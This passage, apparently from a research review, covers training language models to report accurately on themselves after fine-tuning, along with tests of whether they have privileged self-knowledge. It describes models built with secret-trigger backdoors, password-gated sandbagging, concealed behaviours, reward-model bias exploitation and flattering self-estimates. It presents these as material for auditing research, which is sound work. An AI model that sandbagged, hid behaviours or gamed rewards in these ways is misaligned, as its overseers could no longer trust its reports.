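| Stage | Accuracy | AUROC | Illusion rate | Omission rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 67.2% | 0.688 | 68% | 12% |
| After the knowledge update | 67.9% | 0.603 | 60% | 28% |
| After knowledge-delta training | 69.9% | 0.770 | 48% | 19% |
| After reinforcement learning | 69.2% | 0.809 | 43% | 18% |

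Knowledge-delta training accounts for most of the gain. Over four independent runs, it averaged an AUROC of 0.777 with a standard deviation of 0.009, so the rise from 0.603 is too large to be due to chance. Other ways of estimating confidence did much worse on the same updated model. The answer's probability scored 0.571, and a lightly trained version of the EliCal adapter scored 0.618.

These results are more a recovery than an improvement. Before any update, the released EliCal adapter reached 0.810, the same as the full procedure achieved afterwards, though EliCal lowered the model's accuracy to 62.2%. The full procedure raised the share of taught questions the model answered from 68% to 96%, so the model gained knowledge while its reports were about as good as the best available before.

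The results are similar on other datasets. The next table gives AUROC on three of them, without further training. In this test, EliCal only scored the original model's answers.

| Questions | Original model, asked directly | Original model with EliCal | After all three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfAware, which includes unanswerable questions | 0.768 | 0.702 | 0.810 |
| Natural Questions | 0.665 | 0.735 | 0.733 |
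| WebQuestions | 0.597 | 0.636 | 0.644 |

When Fu and colleagues repeated the whole procedure using Natural Questions for the training, AUROC rose only from 0.629 to 0.647.

It is unclear how much of the recovery comes from using many versions, because the comparison of stages doesn't include an adapter trained on the last checkpoint alone. Fu and colleagues plausibly argue that an adapter trained on one checkpoint would learn the limits of that checkpoint's knowledge and apply them to others. Label imbalance could also be a problem, since the last checkpoint gets 96.6% of the taught questions right and would supply about 28 "yes" labels for every "no". But in the earlier experiment with seven models, judgment training on a single updated version was evidently enough to repair reports about that version.

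The labels also varied less than in the Burkina Faso example. Accuracy on the taught questions rose by about 29 points during the update, so most questions probably kept the same label. An adapter could have memorised those labels.

Training a reporter on many versions should help when the model moves beyond the saved checkpoints. In the test with three successive updates, the frozen adapter, trained on the first update's checkpoints, got worse with each round but was still useful after the third. Some of what it learned carried over to later versions, but retraining was still necessary.

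### Judging before answering

In the reinforcement-learning stage, the model writes some brief reasoning, says whether it can answer, and then gives either an answer or an explanation of what it doesn't know. The reward depends on a label for the question and on what the model does:

| Label | Model says | What follows | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can answer | Yes | Right answer | +2.0 |
| Can answer | Yes | Wrong answer | −1.5 |
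| Can answer | No | Anything | −1.0 |
| Can't answer | No | Valid explanation | +0.5 |
| Can't answer | No | Invalid explanation | −0.5 |
| Can't answer | Yes | Right answer | −0.5 |
| Can't answer | Yes | Wrong answer | −2.0 |

Leaving aside small rewards and penalties for format and length, suppose a question has a probability p of being answerable, the model's answers always agree with the labels, and its explanations are valid. The expected reward is then 4p − 2 for saying "yes" and 0.5 − 1.5p for saying "no", so "yes" is better whenever p is above about 45%.

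A model that learned this perfectly would always say "yes" above 45% and "no" below it. Unlike a proper scoring rule, the reward does not train the model to express how likely it is to be right. In a separate test with Qwen3-8B, the scores did move towards 0 and 1. After knowledge-delta training alone, raising the cut-off made the model answer fewer questions but get a larger share of them right. After reinforcement learning, moving the cut-off made little difference.

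The reward can also bring back stale labels. If the model learns an answer during this stage but is still labeled as unable to answer, it loses 0.5 for answering correctly and gains 0.5 for declining with a good explanation. The harm was probably small here, because the learning rate was very low and held-out accuracy changed by less than a point. Longer training would need new labels.

Letting the model reason before it judges should help on harder problems. Fu and colleagues repeated the earlier test with partial mathematics solutions, this time using the trained judge and checking its reports against whether the solution was right. On 440 problems, AUROC rose from 0.60 with the question alone to 0.74 with three quarters of the solution and 0.91 with all of it.

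### Describing what fine-tuning changed

Answerability needs only a yes or a no. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained an adapter to describe in words how fine-tuning had changed a model. They call the method Diff Interpretation Tuning, after the difference between the weights before and after fine-tuning. In their main experiment, they proceeded as follows:

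1. Choose a topic, such as the NBA, and have another model answer 270 questions as a fan of that topic.
2. Fine-tune a small adapter so that the model brings up the topic only when the user's message starts with a secret code. A penalty keeps its other answers close to the original model's.
3. Repeat this for 4,760 topics, with a separate adapter and a random code for each.
4. Freeze the resulting models and train one reporting adapter on 4,660 of them to answer "What topic were you trained on?"
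5. Ask the remaining 100 models the same question with the reporting adapter attached and without giving the code.

Every model gets the same question, so the adapter can't succeed by memorising answers to questions. It could still memorise each training model, but that wouldn't help with the other 100 models.

A judge model scored the similarity between the reported and actual topics from 1 to 5. Qwen3-4B averaged 4.76, and 87% of its reports scored 5. Without the reporting adapter, its answers to the same question scored 1.21. Goel and colleagues also had OpenAI's o4-mini guess the topic from the model's replies to 20 ordinary questions. Its guesses scored 1.38 without the secret code and 4.73 with it, so the adapter did about as well without the code as o4-mini did with it. Four other models with 1 to 8 billion parameters scored between 4.14 and 4.82.

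The method needs many training models. The average rose from 1.19 with 4 models to 3.24 with 72, 4.17 with 291 and 4.73 with 1,165, then barely rose with more. Models of this size are cheap to fine-tune, however. Each took about 29 seconds on a single processor and cost 1.6 cents, so all 4,760 cost roughly $77, not counting the cost of generating the training text.

Goel and colleagues then tried longer descriptions. They fine-tuned 8,860 models, each on 100 stories that spread the content of one news headline over many sentences, and trained an adapter to state the headline. On 100 held-out models, the adapter's answers averaged 4.22 with Qwen3-4B and 4.56 with Google's Gemma 3 4B. Summaries of a story that the fine-tuned model wrote scored 3.65 and 4.11, partly because the stories contained details that weren't in the headline.

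Wrong reports were rare for the larger models but not for the smallest. With Qwen3-4B, 5% of the reported topics scored 2 or less, compared with 21% for Gemma 3 1B. A more serious weakness is that every model used to train the adapter had a hidden topic, so the adapter was never trained to report that nothing had changed.

The adapter also couldn't report when a behaviour would occur. Goel and colleagues trained another version to state the secret code instead of the topic, and it got none of the 100 test codes right for any of the five models. They speculate that naming the code is harder because the adapter must work backwards from the mechanism that recognises it, whereas it can name a topic just by setting off the hidden behaviour inside the network.

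### Hundreds of planted behaviours

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, used a larger model and a much wider range of behaviours. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B into 682 models, each with a known behaviour:

| Kind of behaviour | Models | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirks | 100 | Mentions tidal pools in any context |
| Rare quirks | 100 | Occasionally adds made-up times |
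| Backdoors | 100 | Introduces errors only when fixing spelling |
| Rules of thumb | 98 | Always chooses the cheapest home |
| Harmful roles | 100 | Downplays fire risks |
| Harmless roles | 100 | Acts as a safety-focused medical expert |
| Sandbagging (underperforming on purpose) | 28 | Answers mathematics questions correctly only with a password |
| Harmful behaviour, often hidden among quirks | 56 | Builds unhealthy dependence in users |

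Their main adapter learned from the first six kinds, which include 598 models. Training had four steps:

1. Train the adapter on 90% of the models to describe each one's behaviour in the first person, for example "When asked to fix spelling, I introduce additional errors instead".
2. Attach it to the other 10% and have a judge score its descriptions from 1 to 10.
3. Pair each description that scored at least 7 with one that scored at least 2 points less. Add pairs that contrast the true description with one of an unrelated behaviour.
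4. Train the adapter on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, a method that makes the better response in each pair more likely relative to the worse one.

Unlike ordinary training on correct examples, steps 2 to 4 penalise plausible but false descriptions. Adding these steps improved reports on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of model.

Larger models gave much better reports. With only the first training step, the share of held-out behaviours that Qwen3 models described correctly rose from 37.7% at 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% at 14 billion. Without an adapter, it stayed below 10% at every size. Training on more kinds of behaviour also helped. The 14-billion-parameter model scored 20.5% after training on one kind and 64.4% after training on seven. Adding more models of the same kind mattered less, and training on 40% of the models gave nearly the same results as training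 on all of them.

The labels describe the behaviour the researchers meant to train into each model, rather than behaviour they measured. Some of the models with rare quirks never showed their quirk in testing, so their labels were false. When Shenoy and colleagues trained a smaller adapter without those models, the results hardly changed. An adapter trained on such labels learns to report what fine-tuning was meant to instil, which may differ from what the model does.

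False reports are the method's main weakness. When Shenoy and colleagues attached the adapter to models without the training behaviours, it often described those behaviours anyway, especially with the original Llama model, where many of the reports were false in this way. Adding models with harmless roles to the training examples also lowered the rate at which the adapter correctly reported one group of misaligned behaviours, from an average of 40.5% to 25.6%. Shenoy and colleagues suspect that so many examples of helpful behaviour biased the adapter against reporting harmful behaviour.

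Asking narrower questions may reduce false reports. In one experiment, the researchers added yes/no questions about whether the model had a particular behaviour, and the adapter learned to answer them with over 90% accuracy. But developers can ask such questions only about behaviours they have already thought of.

### Side effects that nobody planted

A developer who fine-tunes a customer-service model may want to know whether the training has unintentionally made it less safe. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) trained reporters on changes like this in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*. They downloaded 213 fine-tuned adapters for Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B from Hugging Face, a public model repository, and measured how each adapter changed the model's safety.

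They gave every version 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, such as cyberattacks and fraud, and had another model score each response from 1 to 5 for harmful compliance. Each version's label for a category was the change in its average score from the original model's, on a five-step scale from "substantially safer" to "substantially riskier". With 213 models, this took over 320,000 scored responses. These are self-report labels in the strict sense, because they were measured on the frozen models that the reports describe.

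The researchers trained on nine categories and left out four. They also set aside about a tenth of the models for testing, and put all adapters from the same Hugging Face account in the same group so that near-copies wouldn't make the test easier. They compared a standard reporting adapter with a "delta-aware" one, which separately receives the output of the original weights and the change made by fine-tuning. They also trained a classifier on the model's internal values. The table gives the average of accuracy and macro-F1. Macro-F1 averages F1 over the possible labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones.

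| Test | Always giving the most common label | Classifier | Standard adapter | Delta-aware adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New models, familiar categories | 39.5 | 48.5 | 51.9 | 52.1 |
| Familiar models, new categories | 30.4 | 54.1 | 49.4 | 52.3 |
| New models, new categories | 33.7 | 36.8 | 35.3 | 41.3 |

The adapters beat the constant answer even when both the model and the category were new, so they had learned something general. But the margin in that test was small, and the averages combine two base models with different results. When asked whether a model had become safer, riskier or neither, the delta-aware adapter was right 56.3% of the time with Qwen, compared with 48.4% for the constant answer, and 51.9% of the time with Gemma, compared with 51.0%. There were also only about 20 test models across both families.

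The classifier did about as well as the adapters overall, so a developer who only wants a safety rating may not need a model that reports on itself. But an adapter can also describe how fine-tuning changed the model. Yoshida and colleagues trained adapters to write reports of 200 to 300 words comparing the fine-tuned model's responses with the original's. A judge checked how much of the real change the reports covered and how much of their content was true. On both base models and in all three tests, the fine-tuned model's reports scored much higher with an adapter than without one, and the delta-aware adapter always did best.

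### Is the reporter still the model it describes?

Freezing protects the described model during training, but getting a report still requires attaching the adapter. The report therefore comes from a network with weights θ + φ, while the label describes a model with weights θ. The reports concern exactly the model that will be used if the developer detaches the adapter for ordinary work, but leaving it attached may change the model's behaviour too.

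This happened in the experiments of Fu and colleagues, who measured the training labels with the judging adapter off but tested the reports against answers the model gave with it on. Attaching the adapter raised held-out accuracy from 67.9% to 69.9%, so at least 20 of the 1,000 answers went from wrong to right. The AUROC of 0.770 therefore measures the reports against a slightly different model from the one that supplied the training labels. The mismatch is small, but a larger adapter or longer training could widen it.

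Detaching the adapter doesn't settle whether it gives an undistorted view of the model while it is on. Goel and colleagues point out that the order in which weight changes are added makes no difference. If M is the original model, δ the fine-tuning and A the reporting adapter, then

(M + A) + δ = (M + δ) + A

We can therefore think of M + A as a fixed interpreter that receives δ as its input, or of M + δ as a fine-tuned model to which A adds the ability to describe itself. Although the weights add up, their effects on behaviour don't, because each layer's output becomes the next layer's input. The adapter may strengthen, weaken or distort the behaviour it is supposed to report. Goel and colleagues list this interference as a limitation, along with the reporter's lack of access to the original model for comparison.

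The delta-aware adapter is an attempt to solve both problems. At each layer where it operates, let h be the output of the original weights and Δh the change that fine-tuning adds. During a report, the two designs produce

standard: h + Δh + (adapter's contribution, computed from the layer's input)

delta-aware: h + (adapter's contribution, computed from h and Δh separately)

The delta-aware version doesn't add Δh itself, so the fine-tuning affects the report only through the adapter's output. The network can therefore use information about the change without behaving like the fine-tuned model. Leaving out the direct addition seemed to help. On new Qwen models and new categories, macro-F1 over the five labels was 32.5, versus 26.6 when Yoshida and colleagues added Δh back in the usual way, although scores for that version varied widely between runs. Giving the adapter only the sum of h and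 Δh reduced the score to 17.5.

However, this design gives up part of the original idea. In the self-simulation account of Binder and colleagues, a model reports through its ordinary computation and can use whatever that computation produces. The delta-aware adapter is closer to an inspector built from the same network. It also requires fine-tuning that keeps h and Δh separate, as an adapter does, because a network whose original weights were changed directly no longer computes them separately.

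### New behaviours, larger changes and later models

A reporter can keep working as a model is trained further only if it can handle changes unlike those in its own training. Goel and colleagues found almost no transfer between their two tasks. When they attached the topic adapter to models trained on news stories, its reports scored 1.25 with Qwen3-4B and 1.08 with Gemma 3 4B. The news adapter scored 1.22 and 1.16 on the topic models. These scores are close to what the same models scored without an adapter. But changing only the secret code did little harm. The topic adapter still scored 4.58 when the signal was an invisible character at a random place in the message.

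Shenoy and colleagues trained their adapter more broadly, and it generalized further. They tested it on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that were trained to have one of 14 kinds of hidden behaviour and then trained not to admit it. Some had learned the behaviour from synthetic documents instead of example conversations, a method that the adapter's training had not covered. An AI investigator that could use the adapter identified the behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. However, the investigator could make ten guesses, so it could succeed even if nine were wrong.

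Three other tests produced useful but incomplete reports:

- Nine models obeyed harmful requests written in a cipher and behaved normally otherwise. With five guesses each, a procedure that summarised the adapter's reports identified the unsafe compliance 57.8% of the time. Individual reports were right only 7% to 28% of the time and never mentioned the cipher.
- One model had learned to exploit 52 known biases in the system that scored its training. It admitted 16 of them with the adapter and 2 without, but never stated the aim that connected them.
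- Two models from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, were sandbagging. The adapter claimed some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of its reports on them, compared with 15.8% for similar models that weren't sandbagging. It usually got the details wrong and described passwords like those in its training examples.

More variety may not be enough to close these gaps. With Qwen3-14B, correct reports on AuditBench rose from 1.9% to 10.0% when the adapter was trained on five kinds of behaviour instead of one, but adding two more kinds brought no further gain.

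Larger weight changes were a problem for only one of the two models that Goel and colleagues tested. They trained the topic adapter on fine-tuning of rank 1, the smallest possible, and it worked almost equally well on fine-tuning up to rank 64. When fine-tuning changed all the weights, the adapter still scored 4.58 on Gemma 3 4B, but its score on Qwen3-4B fell to 2.75. Those Qwen models had learned the hidden behaviour, since they showed it nearly every time a question included the secret code. Reporting adapters with ranks up to 128 did no better than those of rank 16.

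A new base model raises a different difficulty, because it may already have behaviours that used to come from fine-tuning. Shenoy and colleagues tested this with two AuditBench behaviours. An adapter reported them 22% and 26% of the time when fine-tuning introduced them after the adapter's training, but only 8% and 10% of the time when the adapter was trained on a base model that already had them. Neither model ever admitted the behaviour without an adapter, so some of the skill carried over. But the adapters were much better at reporting what had changed since the base model than what the base model already did.

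Neither Goel and colleagues nor Shenoy and colleagues attached an adapter trained on one base model to that model's successor. The declining AUROC over three small updates and the poor result with fully fine-tuned Qwen models suggest that the adapter would lose accuracy. If the successor had layers of a different size, the adapter wouldn't fit. The developer would then have to fine-tune a new collection of models and train a new reporter. Judging by the tests with fewer training models, this might take about 270 models for a reporter like that of Shenoy and colleagues, or over 1,000 for the topic task.

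## Do the reports draw on the model itself, or on patterns any model could learn?

A model that bases its reports on its own current answers can still report accurately after a change that nobody foresaw, whereas one that relies on a rule it learned from its labels, as in the earlier example about minor rivers, can do so only if the change fits the rule.

A learned rule can remain accurate after some updates. If a model has learned to say "I can't answer" when a question is obscure, and an update teaches it only well-known facts, the rule still works. But a developer usually can't tell beforehand whether the rule will still work after the next update.

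Any other model could learn the same rule from the same labels. We can therefore test what a model relies on by checking whether another model predicts it as well as the model predicts itself. *Privileged access* is a model's ability to predict itself better than another model can from the same evidence.

### The comparison test

Binder and colleagues tested for privileged access in four steps:

1. Train a model to predict properties of its own responses. Call the result M1.
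2. Run M1 and record its responses.
3. Train a different model, M2, to predict M1's responses, using the same number and mix of examples.
4. Ask both models to predict M1's responses to kinds of prompt that neither has trained on.

If M1 had learned only patterns in the examples, M2 could have learned them too, and M1 should have no consistent advantage. It did have one:

| Model being predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model's predictions |
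|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |

Because the advantage appeared in both directions, it can't be due to one model being more capable. More data didn't remove it either. When Binder and colleagues varied the number of examples, GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000. But GPT-3.5 predicted itself only 0.8 points better than another model predicted it.

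M2 also had slightly better labels. Self-prediction training changed M1's behaviour a little, and M2 learned from M1's responses after that change, while M1 learned from responses recorded before it. M1 still predicted its new behaviour better than M2 did, but the change was too small to make this a strong test of whether M1's predictions track changes in its behaviour.

The advantage disappeared when the researchers asked about sycophancy. They trained models to predict whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would sway an answer. Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%. Guessing the most common outcome would give 50%, so both had learned something about Llama, but Llama's reports gave no sign of drawing on anything that GPT-4o lacked. Reports about sycophancy are more useful to developers than predictions of the second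 letter of a response.

### An early version with two similar models

Kadavath and colleagues asked a related question in 2022. Their P(IK) score was meant to show whether a particular model knew an answer, but it might have measured only how hard the question was for any model. To check, they compared two models with 12 billion parameters and the same architecture. Model A was trained on four repetitions of a high-quality dataset, and Model B on one copy of it mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. After training each model to predict its own success, they looked at trivia questions that only one model answered correctly.

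| Questions | Average confidence of A | Average confidence of B |
|---|---|---|
| 650 that A alone answered correctly | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| 826 that B alone answered correctly | 0.408 | 0.477 |

Each model was only about six points more confident on the questions it could answer than on those it couldn't. This difference doesn't establish privileged access, because each model had trained on its own labels and could have learned from them which topics it was bad at.

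A second experiment removed this problem by training both models on the same labels. When the labels described B, the model that started as B reached an AUROC of 0.872 and the one that started as A reached 0.846. When the labels described A, both reached 0.863. B therefore had a small advantage in predicting itself, and A had none. Kadavath and colleagues scored these predictions against answers from the original models, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model's reports would have changed to match if the model itself had changed.

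### Is the advantage only a matter of resemblance?

Llama and GPT-4o differ in their training data, architecture and typical behavior. Llama might therefore predict its own behavior better than another model does only because the other model is unlike it. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) raises this objection to the comparison between models and introduces a test that takes resemblance into account.

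They used 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, including some that differed only in the random seed at the start of training. For pairs of sentences that differed in grammaticality, they measured each model's preference in two ways. The direct measure was

log P(first sentence) − log P(second sentence)

where P is the probability the model assigns to the sentence. The other measure came from asking the model which sentence was better English, or whether each was acceptable. They then calculated how well the stated preferences of each model A matched the direct preferences of each model B, including cases where A and B were the same model.

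More similar models predicted each other better. If models also had privileged access to themselves, the match should have been higher when A and B were the same model than their similarity alone would predict. Song and colleagues found no such effect. After controlling for similarity, they found that models matched themselves slightly less well than expected, and predicted a version of themselves with a different seed about as well as they predicted themselves. The results were similar when the researchers asked models which word better continued a text, even for nonsense sentences and random words, where the models couldn't agree just by knowing the right answer.

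This is weaker evidence against trained self-reports than the number of models suggests. Song and colleagues did not train the models to report on themselves, and the correlations for grammar never exceeded 0.25, even within a model. Their prompts also asked about English, and a model can answer "Is the following sentence acceptable in English?" from what it has learned about grammar, without using the probability it would give the sentence.

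Their objection still identifies a weakness in comparing Llama with GPT-4o, but a near-identical model also has a limitation for tracking. It may predict its twin by working out what it would do itself, which works only while the two behave alike. If a developer updates one twin, the other will still simulate the old behaviour. None of the models in this study changed between the two measurements, so the study couldn't show whether a model's reports would diverge from its twin's after an update.

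### Can the question give the answer away?

Other experiments ask a model to report something about its internal values, the numbers its network computes while reading a text. Singh and colleagues show that such reports may not require access to those values.

They first examined an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues (2025), who had Llama 3.1 8B read short descriptions of actions and used its internal values to sort the descriptions into two groups. The model then saw labelled examples and had to assign new descriptions to the right group. It did well, which Ji-An and colleagues took as evidence that it could monitor its internal values. But in one version of the task, the groups largely reflected whether an action was ethical, which a model can judge from the description alone.

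Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethical labels before using them to find a pattern in the model's internal values. The new groups still depended on those values but no longer matched the meaning of the descriptions, and the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always naming the larger group. In another version, the groups came from the main directions in which the internal values varied, and simple classifiers that saw only the input words matched or beat the model.

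Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in a test of conflicting beliefs. They gave models false statements, such as "The capital of France is Rome", and asked them to predict how strongly they internally favoured the true answer and the false one. A classifier given only the initial representations of "France" and "Rome" did at least as well as the models. For Gemma 3 27B, the classifier was right 57% of the time about the true answer and 50% about the false one, compared with 48% and 42% for the model.

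These controls show that a model could have passed the tests without access to its internal values, but not that it lacks access. The shuffled labels are stronger evidence than the classifiers, but they correspond to an arbitrary pattern that a model may have no easy way to describe.

The third experiment changes the model while it is running. Lindsey (2025), at Anthropic, added a pattern representing a concept to a model's internal values and asked whether it detected an injected "thought". Singh and colleagues added a condition that injected nothing and instead used the prompt to tell the model it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had detected real injections, often reported an injection in this condition too. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third answer, neither model reliably distinguished prompt manipulation from injection.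 Their earlier success might therefore have come from detecting that something was unusual.

The injection changes the model temporarily without changing its weights, and the model reports only whether something interfered with it, so this experiment doesn't test whether a model can describe new behaviour. Singh and colleagues accept that Binder and colleagues' self-prediction results meet the condition of privileged access. They doubt that those results show the stronger kind of introspection described earlier, but tracking doesn't require it.

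### Single answers and general habits

Developers often want to know how a model tends to behave across many situations. Blandfort and Pawar tested several ways of predicting this for 12 models from six companies, counting versions with and without extended reasoning separately. In their sycophancy test, for example, they measured how often a model gave up a correct answer under pressure in each exam subject, then compared these rates with the predictions. The table shows average correlations over all their tests.

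| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, given the same questions but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, averaged | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | 0.53 |

Seeing the questions helped models predict behaviour, but being asked about themselves gave them no advantage. A model's predictions matched its own behaviour at 0.27 and other models' behaviour at 0.25. When models read records of past behaviour, they predicted themselves from their own records no better than they predicted other models from those models' records. Asking models about themselves mainly made their reports more flattering: on tests where a high rate was harmful, they estimated their own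 rates 15 percentage points lower than those of AI agents in general.

A model can't show special knowledge of itself on a test where all models behave alike. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of the measurable variation was specific to each model:

specific share = 1 − (r / c)²

Here r is the correlation between the model's behaviour and the other models' average, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. If r were 0.6 and c were 0.9, the share would be about 56%. The actual shares ranged from about 4% for exam accuracy to about 97% for tests of whether AI agents follow policies. The failure is therefore more informative on the agent tests, but in those tests the models saw only the start of a long interaction, and the rest may have been hard to predict.

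After the researchers accounted for other models' behaviour, a model's predictions from the exact questions still correlated weakly (0.12) with its own behaviour. Some of this correlation could come from general knowledge that the other models lacked.

In these comparisons, the models stayed the same throughout. The appendix describes a different experiment, in which Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on their own measured behaviour and then measured them again. They used three training sets:

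- *Rates.* The model sees several yes/no questions of one kind and states how many out of 100 such questions it would answer "yes".
- *Deviations.* The model sees the same kind of examples but states how many more or fewer times it would say "yes" than a typical model.
- *Single responses.* The model sees one prompt and predicts a property of its response, as in the training of Binder and colleagues. This set has 30,000 examples.

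To check the results, the researchers looked at how much more readily a model affirms a behaviour when doing so means saying "yes" than when it means saying "no". This tendency varies between models. After one round of training, the models predicted it much better on 40 kinds of question they had not trained on.

| Model | Match with own behaviour before training | After training, match with new behaviour | After training, match with old behaviour |
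|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

Gemma's and DeepSeek's behaviour changed little, so their reports fitted both versions about equally well. Qwen's changed more, and its reports fitted the old version better. Llama 3.3 70B's changed the most, but the paper's table and text contradict each other about which version its reports fitted, so that result is inconclusive.

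Reports could also become more accurate after training because the model has become easier for anyone to predict. On a test of demographic bias, rate training raised the correlation between Gemma's reports and its behaviour from 0.00 to 0.41. But the correlation between other models' average behaviour and Gemma's also rose, by 0.12, because the training had made Gemma more typical. Subtracting this leaves a gain of 0.29 that may be specific to Gemma. The same calculation leaves gains of between 0.07 and 0.14 for the other three models.

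With the deviation training set, the remaining gain was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.11 for Llama, but DeepSeek had a small loss. Training Llama on single responses left almost no gain. Subtracting correlations is only a rough correction, and Blandfort and Pawar didn't train a second model on the same labels, so these gains are not a full test of privileged access.

The clearest result came from the third training set, where learning to predict single responses did little to help the models describe their general behaviour. Llama's accuracy in predicting single responses rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, and Qwen3-30B's rose from 34.2% to 70.2%. But the average correlation between their self-reports and their general behaviour rose only from 0.18 to 0.19 for Llama and from 0.13 to 0.20 for Qwen.

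Blandfort and Pawar suggest an explanation, which they have not tested. As in self-simulation, training can teach a model to report a property of a response that its network already computes. But no single run of the network contains the rate at which the model does something across hundreds of prompts. Training on rates may therefore teach it only to associate each kind of question with a number. If so, a report of a single response could follow later changes in the weights, while a stated rate would stay the same until someone trained the model to state a new one.

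One proposal is to compare a model's estimate of an overall rate with the average of its predictions for individual questions. If the average is more accurate, it might also stay accurate for longer, because each prediction could reflect the current model.

### Evidence from models without self-report training

*Me, Myself, and π* reports that models can have privileged access without special training. In its benchmark, models predict, for example, a particular word of their own response, or what they would decide in an ethical dilemma after reasoning step by step. In each case, they must answer without writing out the reasoning first. Across the tasks, models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021).

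The researchers chose tasks on which models give very different responses, so knowing how AI models usually behave would not be enough to predict their responses. This partly answers Blandfort and Pawar's concern that self-reports contain only general knowledge, but it strengthens Song and colleagues' objection, because an outside model is at a greater disadvantage the more it differs from the model it has to predict. The outside models also received no training on the target's behaviour, so they didn't have the same evidence as the target.

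These models were unchanged too, but another experiment in *Me, Myself, and π* did change a model. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to begin its responses to 500 prompts with arbitrary words, then asked it what its first or second word would be. Its training included no such questions, but its predictions moved towards the new words. This resembles tracking, but the model may simply have learned to produce a certain word whenever a certain prompt appeared, even inside a question about itself. The researchers also allowed only 50 possible words as answers and didn't compare the model with an outside predictor.

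### Changing the model before the comparison

Most of these experiments either compare a model with an outside predictor or change the model after measuring it.

| Experiment | Outside comparison | Change after the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Kadavath and colleagues, shared labels | Another model trained on the same labels | Self-report training, with no new measurement |
| Binder and colleagues, comparison between models | Another model trained on newer labels | Small change from self-report training |
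| Song and colleagues | Other models, with similarity taken into account | None |
| Singh and colleagues, classification | Classifiers that saw only the input | None |
| Blandfort and Pawar, main tests | Other models and questions about AI in general | None |
| Blandfort and Pawar, fine-tuning | Other models' average behaviour | Self-report training, followed by a new measurement |
| *Me, Myself, and π*, comparison between models | Other models without the target's data | None |
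| *Me, Myself, and π*, fine-tuning | None | Training on new responses |

Binder and colleagues deliberately changed GPT-4o's behaviour and argued that another model would be unlikely to change in the same way. GPT-4o's success at reporting its new behaviour was therefore indirect evidence of privileged access. Guo and colleagues came closer to a combined test. They trained a copy on their model's new behaviour, and the copy still described that behaviour less accurately than the model itself did. However, the behaviour had changed only as a side effect of self-report training.

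A fuller test could begin with one model trained to report on itself. The developer would save a frozen copy and then update the original with examples that contain no self-reports. Next, the developer would show the frozen copy those examples as text and explain that the other model had trained on them. The frozen copy would then have the same information about the change, but its weights would be the same as before. Both models would predict the updated model's responses to new questions, and the developer would measure those responses several times to rule out chance differences.

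Suppose the update changes the response to 200 of 1,000 questions. The updated model predicts 130 of these correctly and the frozen copy predicts 80, while each predicts 720 of the other 800 correctly. The updated model's accuracy is then 65% on the changed questions, against 40% for the frozen copy, but the overall gap is only 85% to 80%. The developer should report accuracy separately on the changed and unchanged questions. Both scores are needed because a predictor of yes/no behaviour could get every changed question right just by always reversing the old label.

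A different model trained on fresh labels from the updated model could serve as a second outside predictor, as in the original comparison test. It would have more information than the updated model, whose self-report training used only old labels. If the updated model still predicted better, patterns in the new behaviour would be a poor explanation for its advantage. If the updated model did worse, it might still have privileged access, but the developer would get better predictions from the outside model.

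For reports about knowledge, the most informative questions would be those the model could answer before the update but can't answer now. An outside predictor can read the list of new facts and guess that the model has learned them, but it can't tell much from the list about which old facts the model has lost. The heavy update by Fu and colleagues would provide many such questions, because the model lost at least 126 of its correct answers to the 1,000 held-out questions. If the updated model could identify those questions better than the frozen copy could, its reports would reflect a change that neither the old labels nor the update examples described.
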